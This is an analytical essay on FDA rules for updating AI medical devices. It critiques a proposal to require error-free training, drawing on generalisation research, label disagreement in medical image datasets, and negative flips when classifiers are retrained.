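A plan can cover only what the manufacturer thought of in advance. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict their changes when they apply. The CT company could plan its correction because the trial had already revealed the weakness. If the problem had appeared two years later, on a scanner that did not exist during the trial, a plan that named only the Corvin would not have helped.

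Manufacturers can partly solve this by describing a kind of change instead of a particular one. In the FDA's skin lesion example, the plan sets minimum camera specifications and minimum software performance rather than naming the phones that the company may add. The CT company could likewise propose to retrain for any make of scanner on which sensitivity fell below 85%, using the same tests each time. It is uncertain how far the FDA would accept this, because it also asks for a small number of specific changes.

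Some changes will always fall outside the plan, and there is a good argument for reviewing them separately. The FDA authorises a plan based on its judgement that the tests would expose the likely harms of the listed changes, and it has made no such judgement about a change nobody foresaw.

### What the public can see

Critics also object that plans move decisions out of public view. When an update needs a new 510(k), the FDA normally publishes a summary or the company must supply information on request. Under a plan, the company files no new application. It tests the update, decides whether it has passed and keeps the results in its own records. The FDA can inspect these records, but a hospital may not know how narrowly the update passed or how many earlier versions failed.

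The public summaries give some reason for concern. Among the AI devices authorised in 2024, fewer than one in five had complete public figures for sensitivity and specificity, and only 15.5% of summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. Citeline reported that little information was available on whether plans were working as intended.

In reply, the FDA can point to its recommendation that public documents summarise the planned changes, the tests, the performance an update must reach and how users will learn about it. It also recommends that the label, after an update, describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. But these are only recommendations, and manufacturers may leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

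The FDA could demand more without waiting for Congress. The 2022 law lets it set performance requirements for each change, and require labeling for safe use as the device changes and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. It could use the labeling power to require that users of the CT software see the results for each make of scanner after every update.

The same law limits how much one company's improvements affect its competitors. If a rival uses the CT software as the predicate for its own 510(k), it must compare its product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The rival could therefore match the original 80% sensitivity on Corvin scans, even if the updated software reaches 92%. The improved version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

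## Does removing every training error reduce errors on new patients?

No mathematical result guarantees that removing a classifier's last few training errors will make it more accurate on new patients. In experiments, networks with no training errors have ranged from very accurate on new images to no better than guessing. Deng's case would be much stronger if removing those errors did mean fewer wrong results for patients, because the FDA would then have a reason to care about training errors.

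### Two error rates

Suppose a developer trains a classifier *h* on *n* labelled images. Its training error is

*R*ₙ(*h*) = (number of the *n* training images that *h* gets wrong) / *n*.

Now suppose that new patients arrive at random from a fixed population. The expected error on new cases is

*R*(*h*) = the probability that *h* gets the next patient's image wrong.

A developer can calculate *R*ₙ exactly but can only estimate *R*, because nobody has images of the whole population.

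Making *R*ₙ zero determines the classifier's answers only for the *n* training images. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that there are always many classifiers that fit the same data perfectly but behave differently on all other data. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores each training image with its label and returns "no disease" for any other image. If identical images always have the same label, its training error is zero, but it misses every new patient who has the disease.

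A one-nearest-neighbour rule is more useful. It compares a new image with every stored image, for example by adding up the squared differences between their pixels, and copies the label of the closest match. The closest match to a training image is itself, so this rule also makes no training errors, provided no image appears twice with different labels. Its accuracy on new patients depends on whether images with similar pixels usually have the same diagnosis, and often they do not. For example, a photograph taken in dimmer light may be closer to a photograph of another patient's eye than to an earlier photograph of the same eye.

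This simple rule would satisfy both rights that Deng proposes for patients. It has no training errors, and when a doctor finds a new mistake, the manufacturer can correct it by storing the photograph with the right label. Yet nobody would want to use it without first finding out how often it is wrong about new patients.

In *Disjunctive Normal Networks*, Sajjadi, Seyedhosseini and Tasdizen (2014) described a neural network that can reach zero training error on any finite dataset by treating every example as its own cluster. They expected a network set up this way to do badly on new data and recommended using far fewer clusters.

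### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little a perfect training score can mean. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with one picked at random, so that a frog might carry the label "truck", and trained several networks with the usual settings. These are some of their results:

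| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, with random cropping of the images | True | 100% | 89.3% |
| Small Inception | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | True | 100% | 52.4% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | Random | 100% | 10.5% |
| Small Inception | Random | 100% | 9.8% |

Inception is a convolutional network, a design that suits images. The plain network is closer to the ones Deng uses. All five have the same training score, but their error rates on new images range from 11% to 90%. With ten labels, guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Recht, explains that a network trained on random labels cannot be expected to do better than guessing, because those labels have no relationship to the test labels.

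Deng writes that the new method can learn any finite dataset without error if no image appears twice with different labels. That would include a set of retinal photographs labelled at random. A classifier trained on those photographs would score 100% on them but be useless to patients. So a perfect training score from this method is not, by itself, evidence that the classifier has learned to recognise a disease.

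A network can also fit arbitrary labels with surprisingly few weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* images of *d* numbers each. RetinaMNIST has 1,080 training photographs, and Deng gives each network 900 numbers per photograph, so about 3,060 weights could be enough. Each of the three networks in Deng's RetinaMNIST model has about 105,000 weights.

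On ImageNet, the version of Inception with fewer training errors did worse on new images. Trained without any of the usual techniques against overfitting, Inception correctly classified 99.53% of the training images and 59.80% of the test images. When training used altered copies of the images, a penalty on large weights, and random switching-off of parts of the network, training accuracy fell to 92.18% and test accuracy rose to 77.84%.

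The first of these networks reached its peak test accuracy, 63.16%, partway through training and then got worse. Deng would blame the route that training took through the possible weights, and a better route may well exist. But the developer needs images that were not used for training to discover that this route was poor. Test accuracy does not always decline this way, since Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10.

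These results also allow a fairer comparison for Deng and Heath's ImageNet model. Its 98.3% was a training accuracy, unlike the 91.0% they compared it with. The ordinary Inception network of 2016 had already reached 99.53% on training images, and it got two in five new images wrong. Deng and Heath also write that a smaller version of their model, with an accuracy of about 96%, had outperformed all conventional methods in the literature. That is incorrect for training accuracy, since Inception's was higher, and they did not measure test accuracy. They left out the validation images because they suspected that contradictory labels in the dataset would confuse the results.

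### Error-free training before 2023

Besides the 2018 proof about SGD, years of reported results are evidence against Deng and Heath's claim that errorless training was unknown before 2023. Researchers had already trained networks to make no training errors on the same handwritten digits that Deng used to introduce tunnelling.

For *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) trained networks on 50,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits and kept the other 10,000 for validation. They shrank each digit to 100 pixels and used ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A network with one hidden layer of 32 units reached zero training error. It had 3,520 weights, less than a quarter of the 15,910 adjustable numbers in Deng's smallest MNIST network, although Deng's had the harder task of fitting all 60,000 digits at full size.

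In *Deep Gradient Boosting*, Bilal (2019) trained a network with three hidden layers of 500 units on the full 60,000 digits. Bilal compared plain SGD with eight settings of a new training method and repeated each experiment ten times. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the training digits, but average test accuracy ranged from 96.25% to 98.59%, with plain SGD at 98.41%. The network therefore made an average of about 140 to 375 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits, depending on the training method and its settings.

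Zhang and colleagues fit every MNIST training label exactly by solving a large system of linear equations instead of training gradually. This took a workstation under three minutes, and the resulting classifier got about 1.2% of the test digits wrong. Some older methods that combine many simple classifiers, such as random forests and AdaBoost, can also fit their training data perfectly and still do very well on new data.

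The claim about 2023 is therefore wrong as written. A narrower claim may be right, namely that tunnelling gives developers a systematic way to continue when SGD stops with a few images still misclassified. But Deng calls the FDA's standards outdated because of a technological advance, and training without errors was already known to be possible when the FDA issued its draft guidance in January 2025. Neyshabur and colleagues had done their experiment ten years earlier.

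### When a perfect fit helps

Modern networks often match every training label without doing worse on new cases. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this "benign interpolation", though "benign overfitting" is also common. Statisticians used to expect worse results because they thought a model flexible enough to fit every label would also fit the accidents and mistakes in the data. Deng has a point in rejecting the idea that a perfect fit is a bad sign.

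As developers make a model larger, its test error can follow a pattern called double descent. The error falls at first, because a larger model can learn more of the real differences between the classes. It then rises as the model approaches the smallest size at which it can fit all the training data. Beyond that size it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In the MNIST experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues, the test error kept falling as they added units beyond the 32 needed for a perfect fit. Deng and Heath suggest looking for the smallest network that can learn a consistent dataset completely, but a larger one would probably make fewer errors on new patients.

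Researchers do not fully understand why these fits turn out well. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in a huge number of ways, and Neyshabur and colleagues warn that most of them "would horribly overfit", but SGD tends to find good ones. In simple linear models with at least as many adjustable numbers as examples, SGD ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as measured by the sum of their squares. Many researchers suspect that it also tends toward simple solutions in neural networks. But Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to its accuracy on new data. Small weights do not reliably indicate accuracy either. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST digits, the size of the solution's weights nearly doubled while its test error halved.

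Tunnelling starts where SGD stops and then proceeds differently, so evidence about SGD may not apply to it. The resulting fit could be better, worse or equally good. Deng's 2023 plot is encouraging because it shows tunnelling improving test accuracy on MNIST, but MNIST consists of handwritten digits, not medical images.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the best argument for fitting every training image. Large collections of images contain many small groups, such as unusual forms of a disease, and some are so small that the training set has only one example. The classifier can't infer that example's label from the rest of the data, so it has to memorise the label to get it right.

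Memorising the only training example from a group of patients could prevent errors on all the group's other members if about one patient in *n* belongs to it, where *n* is the size of the training set. If the group is far rarer, memorising the example gains almost nothing. A developer cannot tell from one example how common the group is, and in Feldman's model the best policy is to memorise all such examples.

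Feldman also calculated how much a classifier's error rate rises when it fails to fit training examples. In one case, there are 50,000 groups whose sizes follow a typical long-tailed pattern, and the training set has *n* = 50,000 examples. Each example the classifier fails to fit raises its expected error rate by at least about 0.47/*n*. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group, and a classifier that does not fit them well has an error rate about seven percentage points above the best achievable rate of about 15%.

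The argument depends on two conditions. First, getting the single example right must also make the classifier more likely to be right about other members of the group. A lookup table gains nothing because it doesn't meet this condition. Second, the example's label must be more likely right than wrong. If a mislabelled image comes from a large group, the other images already show the correct answer, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* gives the same warning about datasets with many wrong labels.

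According to the same 2025 survey, it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

Feldman's figure of 0.47/*n* per corrected image gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes tunnelling could prevent on new medical images. In DermaMNIST, tunnelling corrected one of 7,007 training images, which would prevent one mistake in about 15,000 new patients. In PathMNIST, it corrected about 190 of 89,996, which would prevent one mistake in about 1,000 new images. The largest gain would be in ChestMNIST without its double-labelled images, where it would prevent about one mistake in 70 new images. The real values could be higher or lower, since these datasets may not follow the pattern in Feldman's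 example. Published error rates on DermaMNIST's test images are around one in five, so nearly all of the mistakes would remain.

### Test accuracies on the same medical datasets

Other researchers have published test results for the datasets on which Deng reached 100% training accuracy. The table compares Deng's figures with the range in the official benchmark, *MedMNIST v2*, and with the highest test accuracy listed in *Combinatorial Network-Based Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Image Analysis* (Wachira, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

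| Dataset | Deng, training images | Official benchmark, test images | Highest listed in 2026, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaMNIST | 100% | 49.3–53.1% | 68.5% |
| FractureMNIST3D | 100% | 39.7–51.7% | 57.9% |
| DermaMNIST | 100% | 71.9–76.8% | 82.7% |
| OrganSMNIST | 100% | 67.2–81.3% | 81.3% |
| BloodMNIST | 100% | 87.8–96.6% | 99.1% |

The first column lists training scores, so it cannot show whether Deng's models are better or worse than the others. Training scores can be very uninformative. Deng's models have the same score on blood cells, which other classifiers identify almost perfectly, and on retinal photographs, which those classifiers often mislabel.

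Deng writes that none of the earlier methods achieved errorless training on any MedMNIST dataset. The official benchmark cannot support that claim because its tables give only test results. Training of its main networks was also stopped early, at a point chosen using the validation images.

*A Shared-Backbone Approach for Multi-Task MedMNIST Classification* (2026) points to the small number of training photographs and their low resolution as reasons RetinaMNIST is difficult. A classifier must also choose among five grades of severity, so an accuracy of 53% does not mean that it misses half of all disease. Many of its mistakes may be one grade too high or too low.

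Published accuracy figures for RetinaMNIST vary widely. *ORViT-DR* (2026) reports 57.0%, which is uncertain by about five percentage points either way because there are only 400 test photographs. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) lists 89.5%, but with an AUC of 0.612, lower than that of any method in the official benchmark. That accuracy is hard to reconcile with such a low AUC and may have been calculated differently.

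Deng has published the weights of three models. The scores to beat are 87.4% on NoduleMNIST3D's 310 test scans, 95.9% on OrganAMNIST's 17,778 test images, and 91.1% on PathMNIST's 7,180 test images. The first two scores come from the list by Wachira and colleagues, and the third comes from the official benchmark.

### What a perfect test score proves

A classifier with a true error rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of getting all *n* independent new cases right. If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is about 5%. So when a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 new cases, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. The bound for any *n* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is close to 3.

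This works only if the classifier was final before anyone tried it on those cases. With training images, the developer keeps adjusting the weights until the answers are right. If the method can fit any consistent labels, a perfect score is certain whether *p* is 1% or 50%, so we can't use the score to tell which is true. Applying 3/*n* to RetinaMNIST's 1,080 training photographs would give an upper bound of about 0.3%, which is far too optimistic given the test results above.

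A training score can provide a bound if the developer had few classifiers to choose from. Suppose training picks one of *M* possible classifiers. The chance that a particular classifier with an error rate above ε fits all *n* images by luck is at most e^(−ε*n*), so the chance that any of the *M* does is at most *M* × e^(−ε*n*). Setting this to 5% gives

ε ≈ (ln *M* + 3) / *n*.

With a separate test set, the classifier is fixed before testing, so *M* is 1, ln *M* is zero and the bound is 3/*n* again. If the developer chose among 1,000 classifiers using 1,080 training images, a perfect fit would still give a low bound of 0.9%. But Deng's RetinaMNIST model has about 315,000 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, *M* would be 2 to the power of 315,000 and the upper bound would be about 200, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

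There are more refined versions of this calculation, including the classical theory that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, which measures the flexibility of a set of classifiers instead of counting them. For large networks, the resulting bounds on error are usually also too loose to be informative.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the cases are independent, but images often are not. The collection behind ChestMNIST has 112,120 X-rays from only 30,805 patients, and a classifier that misreads one X-ray is more likely to misread another from the same person. The rule can also require a large study. To show that a device misses at most 1% of diseased patients, the manufacturer needs 300 diseased patients, which means screening about 3,000 people if one in ten has the disease. Finally, the bound applies only to patients like those in the test, and patients at another hospital may differ.

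### Can test data be defined?

Statisticians define test data as cases that come from the intended population and are independent of everything the developer used to choose the classifier. The average error on these cases is an unbiased estimate of *R*(*h*). This definition answers Deng's objection that nobody can properly define test data.

Deng may mean that a photograph can be test data for one classifier and not for another. But the same is true of training data, and Deng's argument depends on identifying which errors are training errors.

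If the classifier mislabels an image left out of training, Deng would train on it. Until then, the classifier has not been trained on that image, just as it has not been trained on a photograph of the next patient. So if it mislabels 8% of the left-out images, about 8% of new patients can expect a wrong answer. Training on those images corrects the errors but leaves the developer without a way to estimate the new version's error rate on new patients.

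Cross-validation is a standard way to train the final model on all available images and still estimate its error rate. A developer could split RetinaMNIST's 1,600 photographs into five groups of 320, train a classifier on four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat this until each group has been the test set once. Every photograph then contributes to the error estimate. The developer then trains a new classifier on all 1,600. The estimate may be slightly too high for this final classifier, because each of the five tested classifiers learned from only 1,280 photographs.

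Cross-validation requires five extra rounds of training, and it measures how well the training procedure usually works, not how well the final weights perform. If the last round ended at an unusually poor fit, or a programmer made a mistake in it, the estimate would not reflect that. The manufacturer would still need to test the version it meant to sell on new patients.

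## When does a classifier's answer count as an error?

If an image is mislabeled, a classifier's correct answer counts as an error, and a wrong answer that matches the label counts as correct. A ban on known errors therefore requires a settled answer for every image, but doctors do not have one for many medical images.

### How doctors decide the right answer

The easiest reference standard to obtain is a single doctor's reading. For MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders, radiologists at Stanford marked each study "normal" or "abnormal" while writing their usual report.

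A panel vote reduces the effect of one radiologist's mistakes. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) used chest X-rays labelled by a majority vote of five radiologists. If each radiologist is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a faint tumour that one radiologist overlooks is also hard for the others to see.

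Graders can also work in stages. According to *Recent Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Retinal Fluid Segmentation*, students first discarded poor-quality images from the collection used to create OCTMNIST. Four ophthalmologists then graded the rest, and two senior retinal specialists checked the labels.

Biopsy and follow-up add evidence from outside the image, but doctors cannot get it for everyone, and they rarely remove a mole that looks harmless. Follow-up can also be ambiguous, because a cancer that appears a year after a scan may not have existed at the time of the scan. A biopsy needs a pathologist to interpret it. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, explain that the diagnoses in DermaMNIST's source dataset came from biopsies, microscopy of the skin, follow-up visits or expert consensus,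 so some of its labels may rest on tissue samples and others on expert opinion.

Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues (2019) prefer "reference" to "ground truth" in *BIAS*, their guideline for image analysis competitions, because labels usually only approximate a truth that is "forever unknown".

### How often experts disagree

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, Oakden-Rayner (2019) relabelled 714 randomly chosen MURA cases without seeing the original labels. The original labels had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% when measured against the new ones. The two qualified readings therefore differed in 20% to 25% of cases.

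The original radiologists had marked 92% of the fractures as abnormal, but only 60% of the cases with worn joints. MURA's makers had not defined "abnormal", so some of this disagreement may be over what the word means. For example, radiologists might differ on whether a worn joint is normal for an 80-year-old.

Oakden-Rayner also checked the labels in ChestX-ray14, the source of ChestMNIST. Software had extracted these labels from radiologists' reports. For each label, Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 X-rays and judged the labeling by two rules. Under the permissive rule, a label was acceptable if the image could plausibly show the finding. The stricter rule was closer to clinical practice.

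| Label | Correct under the permissive rule | Correct under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | 80% | 50% |
| Infiltration | 66% | 36% |
| Enlarged heart | 70% | 52% |
| Fibrosis | 46% | 26% |
| Emphysema | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 76% | 62% |

The same radiologist judged the same images in both columns, so the differences come entirely from the rule. The figures are rough because each is based on 50 images and one person's opinion. For the enlarged hearts, the 95% confidence interval around 52% runs from about 39% to 65%.

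Most of the images labeled "emphysema" showed air under the skin, a different condition from the lung disease but with a similar name. Other labels were wrong because reports don't describe everything in an image. A radiologist may write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) compared labels for enlarged hearts in another large collection with experts' readings of the images, and also traced most of the disagreement to reporting habits.

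Deng's ChestMNIST model learned only the label for atelectasis. If Oakden-Rayner's sample is typical, 20% to 50% of the X-rays with that label do not show the condition, and a model that reproduced every label would be wrong about those X-rays.

Dermatologists have a similar problem with Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs from two online atlases. Abhishek and colleagues report that two dermatologists reviewed 504 of the photographs and judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labelled disease and 3.4% had the wrong label. The remaining 27.6% fell into neither group.

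### Copies of the same image

Sometimes anyone can confirm a labelling problem from the dataset itself. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) examined 5,318 photographs of the retina and found that 942 belonged to groups of identical images labelled with different diagnoses. Of the 464 such groups, 167 had both "glaucoma" and "healthy" labels.

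Other collections have fewer contradictions. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) found ten pairs of matching images with different labels in a popular set of brain MRI scans. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) found no duplicates in a collection of children's chest X-rays. Deng reported no contradictory labels in PneumoniaMNIST, which comes from that collection.

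Copies with the same label cause a different problem if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, because the classifier can score well by remembering the image. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) reports a 92% overlap between the training and test sets in one version of the retinal scan collection behind OCTMNIST. A classifier scored 91% on that test set, but only 67% when the researchers divided the scans so that no patient was in both sets. A later version has no overlap.

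DermaMNIST has a milder form of the problem. Abhishek and colleagues found 641 skin lesions with photographs in both its training and test sets, so published test scores may be too high.

### What double-labelled images show

Contradictory labels on copies of the same image make some training errors unavoidable, and a developer can calculate how many. If an image appears *k* times and its most common label appears *m* times, at least *k* − *m* of the classifier's answers must differ from the labels. A pair with contradictory labels therefore causes one unavoidable error. The 464 groups of retinal photographs cause at least 464 errors, so no classifier could score above 91.3% on that whole collection.

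The four ChestMNIST pairs that Deng lists would force at least four training errors. Before Deng removed the double-labelled images, the model's accuracy was 99.995% on 78,468 images, which also corresponds to four errors.

Finding these images is useful. *Sample selection with noise rate estimation in noise learning* (2023), a study of training with wrong labels, assumed that every label in OCTMNIST was correct, but Deng later reported 2,906 double-labelled images in it. However, deleting the images does not establish which label was right. Suppose the same retinal scan appears once as "normal" and once as "drusen" (small deposits under the retina). If the developer deletes both copies, the classifier can score 100%, but nobody knows whether it would give the right answer for that patient. If the developer keeps one copy without asking a specialist, the classifier may learn the wrong label.

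Deleting contradictory groups can also make a dataset easier. The researchers who audited the retinal photographs removed every such group, which eliminated 35.8% of the myopia images and 26.5% of the glaucoma images, but only 3.9% of the diabetic retinopathy images. The contradictions were most common among conditions that are hard to tell apart, so a classifier trained on the remaining images would have fewer examples of the cases where training was most needed.

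Two labels that seem to contradict each other may both be right. One eye can have both myopia and glaucoma, but a dataset that allows only one label per image cannot record both. In MedMNIST, two different images could also become identical when shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. Comparing the full-size originals would show whether this had happened.

### When a training error is the right answer

Suppose a developer has 10,000 training images with two possible labels, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Classifier A matches every label. Classifier B differs from the label on 400 images, and in 350 of those cases the label is wrong. (The figures for B are invented.)

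| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Training errors | 0 | 400 |
| Wrong labels reproduced | 500 | 150 |
| Correct labels contradicted | 0 | 50 |
| Answers that are really wrong | 500 | 200 |
| Training accuracy | 100% | 96% |
| True accuracy on these images | 95% | 98% |

More generally, if B contradicts *a* wrong labels and *b* correct ones, it gives 500 − *a* + *b* wrong answers. B therefore gives fewer wrong answers than A on these images whenever *a* is larger than *b*, but a ban on training errors would still refuse B and allow A.

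B's advantage is plausible if the labeling errors are random, because the classifier can learn a pattern from the 9,500 correct labels that the errors do not fit. It is much less likely if the errors are consistent, like the "emphysema" labels, because both classifiers would learn them. The table also does not prove that B would do better on new patients, so the developer would have to test both on them.

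That test needs reliable labels too. If 5% of the test labels were wrong, a classifier that was always right would score only 95%. Even the IDx-DR trial's results depend on its graders. If they had wrongly diagnosed disease in five of the 25 patients the software missed, its sensitivity would have been 89.6% instead of 87.4%.

### The ImageNet review

In 2022, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues checked how many of a strong classifier's mistakes on ImageNet were real (*When does dough become a bagel?*). They used 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which earlier reviewers had listed all the acceptable labels they could find. For 676 of these photographs, the classifier's answer was not on the list.

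A panel of five reviewed these images and discussed the ones they disagreed on. They concluded that about 44% of the supposed mistakes were not clearly wrong. Sometimes the classifier had correctly named something that the earlier reviewers had missed, and sometimes the original label was wrong or the image was ambiguous. In one photograph, the panel confirmed that a yellow car was a taxi by identifying the city from a bridge in the background. After this review, the classifier's measured accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

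The panel rated about 41% of the 378 mistakes that remained after the review as major, meaning that a person who understood the labels would find them obviously wrong.

The panel also reviewed only answers that had been counted as mistakes. It didn't check for answers that matched a wrong label, so the review could raise the classifier's score but was unlikely to lower it. Such matches may be common in classifiers trained on a dataset's own labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that corrected ImageNet labels raised the scores of general-purpose models by up to 10.8% and narrowed the gap between them and classifiers trained on labelled images. This may be because the trained classifiers had learned the labellers' mistakes and got credit for repeating them.

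### Does error-free training find bad labels?

Deng and Heath write that developers should suspect double labelling whenever tunnelling fails to reach zero errors. A defender of error-free training could therefore say that such training exposes bad labels instead of hiding them. ImageNet contains double-labelled images. Kisel and colleagues describe an earlier study that found groups of duplicates in which every copy had a different label, apparently because ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates only within each category.

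But this use of tunnelling only works for images that appear more than once. A wrong label on a unique image doesn't conflict with any other label, so the classifier learns it and the developer has no error to investigate. A program can also find exact copies with much less computation by calculating a short code from each file and listing the files with the same code, as *TPA-ConvNeXt* did for a set of retinal scans.

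A more useful list would be the images that the model still gets wrong after ordinary training, before tunnelling begins. PathMNIST had about 190 of these, few enough for a pathologist to check. If the developer had them checked before tunnelling, training to zero errors would do less harm, though the model would still fit any wrong labels it had already learned in ordinary training.

Established methods look for signs of wrong labels before the classifier has memorised them. *Confident Learning* (2019) applied one such method, called confident learning, to ImageNet. The developer trains a classifier on part of the data and uses it to predict labels for the rest. If it confidently predicts a different label from the one an image already has, that image goes on a list for review. The classifier cannot have memorised the image's label because it never trained on that image.

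Another method tracks the loss on each image during training, since the loss on a wrongly labelled image often stays high for longer. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, found 488 of the wrong labels this way (75.31%) and wrongly flagged 492 correct ones. These figures suggest a dataset of about 10,800 images. Doctors could find three-quarters of the wrong labels by reviewing only the 980 flagged images, but they would miss about 160.

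These methods also have trouble detecting consistent mistakes. If most of the images labeled "emphysema" show air under the skin, the few that show the lung disease look like outliers. Automatic estimates can be far lower than what doctors find. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) estimated that 0.6% of Fitzpatrick17k's labels were wrong, while the two dermatologists found that 3.4% were wrong in their sample.

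Part of the difference may come from what counts as a wrong label. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a test for programs that search for labelling errors in skin images, includes only labels that human reviewers judged "clearly wrong", so a program can do well on it without being any help with a borderline diagnosis.

Better instructions can prevent some labelling mistakes. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had 864 people outline instruments in surgical images. Longer written instructions did not help, but adding example pictures reduced severe errors by a median of 34% across five groups of workers. Yet 76% of the recent medical imaging competitions they examined had published no labelling instructions.

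### What regulators ask when experts disagree

In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe disagreements among the experts who read the images, but it sets no minimum level of agreement. The EU's AI Act requires data to be free of errors only as far as possible.

The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. If a manufacturer compares its product with a weaker method, the agency recommends reporting "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity. It also warns against rechecking only the cases where the product and the comparison method disagree and then calculating accuracy from the revised answers. If IDx had sent only its 25 misses back to the graders, its sensitivity could have gone up but not down.

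A ban on training errors would need similar protection against selective relabelling. Suppose two of three radiologists see a tumour in a training image but the classifier does not detect one. The manufacturer could ask two more radiologists. If neither saw a tumour, the majority would change and the error would disappear from the count, even though the classifier had not changed.

Regulators could limit the ban to training images with strong evidence for the label, such as a biopsy or a unanimous panel. That would answer much of the objection about uncertain labels. Deng's argument is also strongest for these images, because the manufacturer knows the right answer. But this limit would leave out many of the images on which doctors most need help, and a manufacturer could avoid the ban by collecting less evidence about its training images.

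## Can a known error be corrected without creating new ones?

Correcting a classifier's mistake about one patient can make the classifier wrong about others. Both Deng's proposed right to retraining and the planned updates that the FDA allows rely on the manufacturer being able to remove an error once someone has found it. The manufacturer can usually correct the answer for the image in question, but keeping all the answers that were already right is harder.

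### Why one correction changes other answers

Any change to a network's weights can affect its output for every image. Suppose a small classifier describes each image with two numbers, multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "disease". The table shows its scores for three invented images, before and after two different repairs.

| Image | Original weights (1, −1) | First repair (1.3, −0.4) | Second repair (−3.5, 2) |
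|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, missed by the original (1, 2) | −1, wrong | 0.5, right | 0.5, right |
| Healthy (1, 1.5) | −0.5, right | 0.7, wrong | −0.5, right |
| Diseased, found by the original (2, −1) | 3, right | 3, right | −9, wrong |

The first repair adds 0.3 times the missed image's numbers to the weights, a change in the direction gradient descent would take here. This raises the healthy image's score by 0.3 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 1.5) = 1.2, which is enough to cause a false alarm. The other diseased image's score stays the same because the products of its numbers and the missed image's add up to zero.

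The second repair changes the weights only in a direction that does not affect the healthy image's score. Correcting the error this way requires a much larger change, and the classifier now misses the other diseased patient.

No pair of weights classifies all three images correctly, but weights of 12 and 4 would work if the classifier could also add a constant of −19 to every score. Similarly, a large enough network can fit all of a manufacturer's stored images at once, as Deng wants. But that training will also change the scores of future patients' images, which nobody can include in the training set.

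### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose a manufacturer tests both versions on the same 1,000 patients:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 patients from 90% to 93%. It corrects 50 wrong results but makes 20 correct results wrong, so the positive flip rate is 5% and the negative flip rate is 2%. The rise in accuracy is the difference between these rates, so accuracy figures alone cannot show how many patients became worse off.

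*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure for image classifiers. The paper compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same ImageNet photographs from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Replacing one with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips and no gain in accuracy.

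Training on more images also produced negative flips. When Yan and colleagues doubled the number of training images, the error rate fell from 28.6% to 23.7%, but 4.0% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. About 8.9% must therefore have flipped from wrong to right. Starting from the old version's weights instead of random ones did not prevent the negative flips.

They reduced the problem with a method called focal distillation. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss whenever the new version's output departs from the old one's. The penalty for each training image is

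(α + β × *c*) × (distance between the two outputs),

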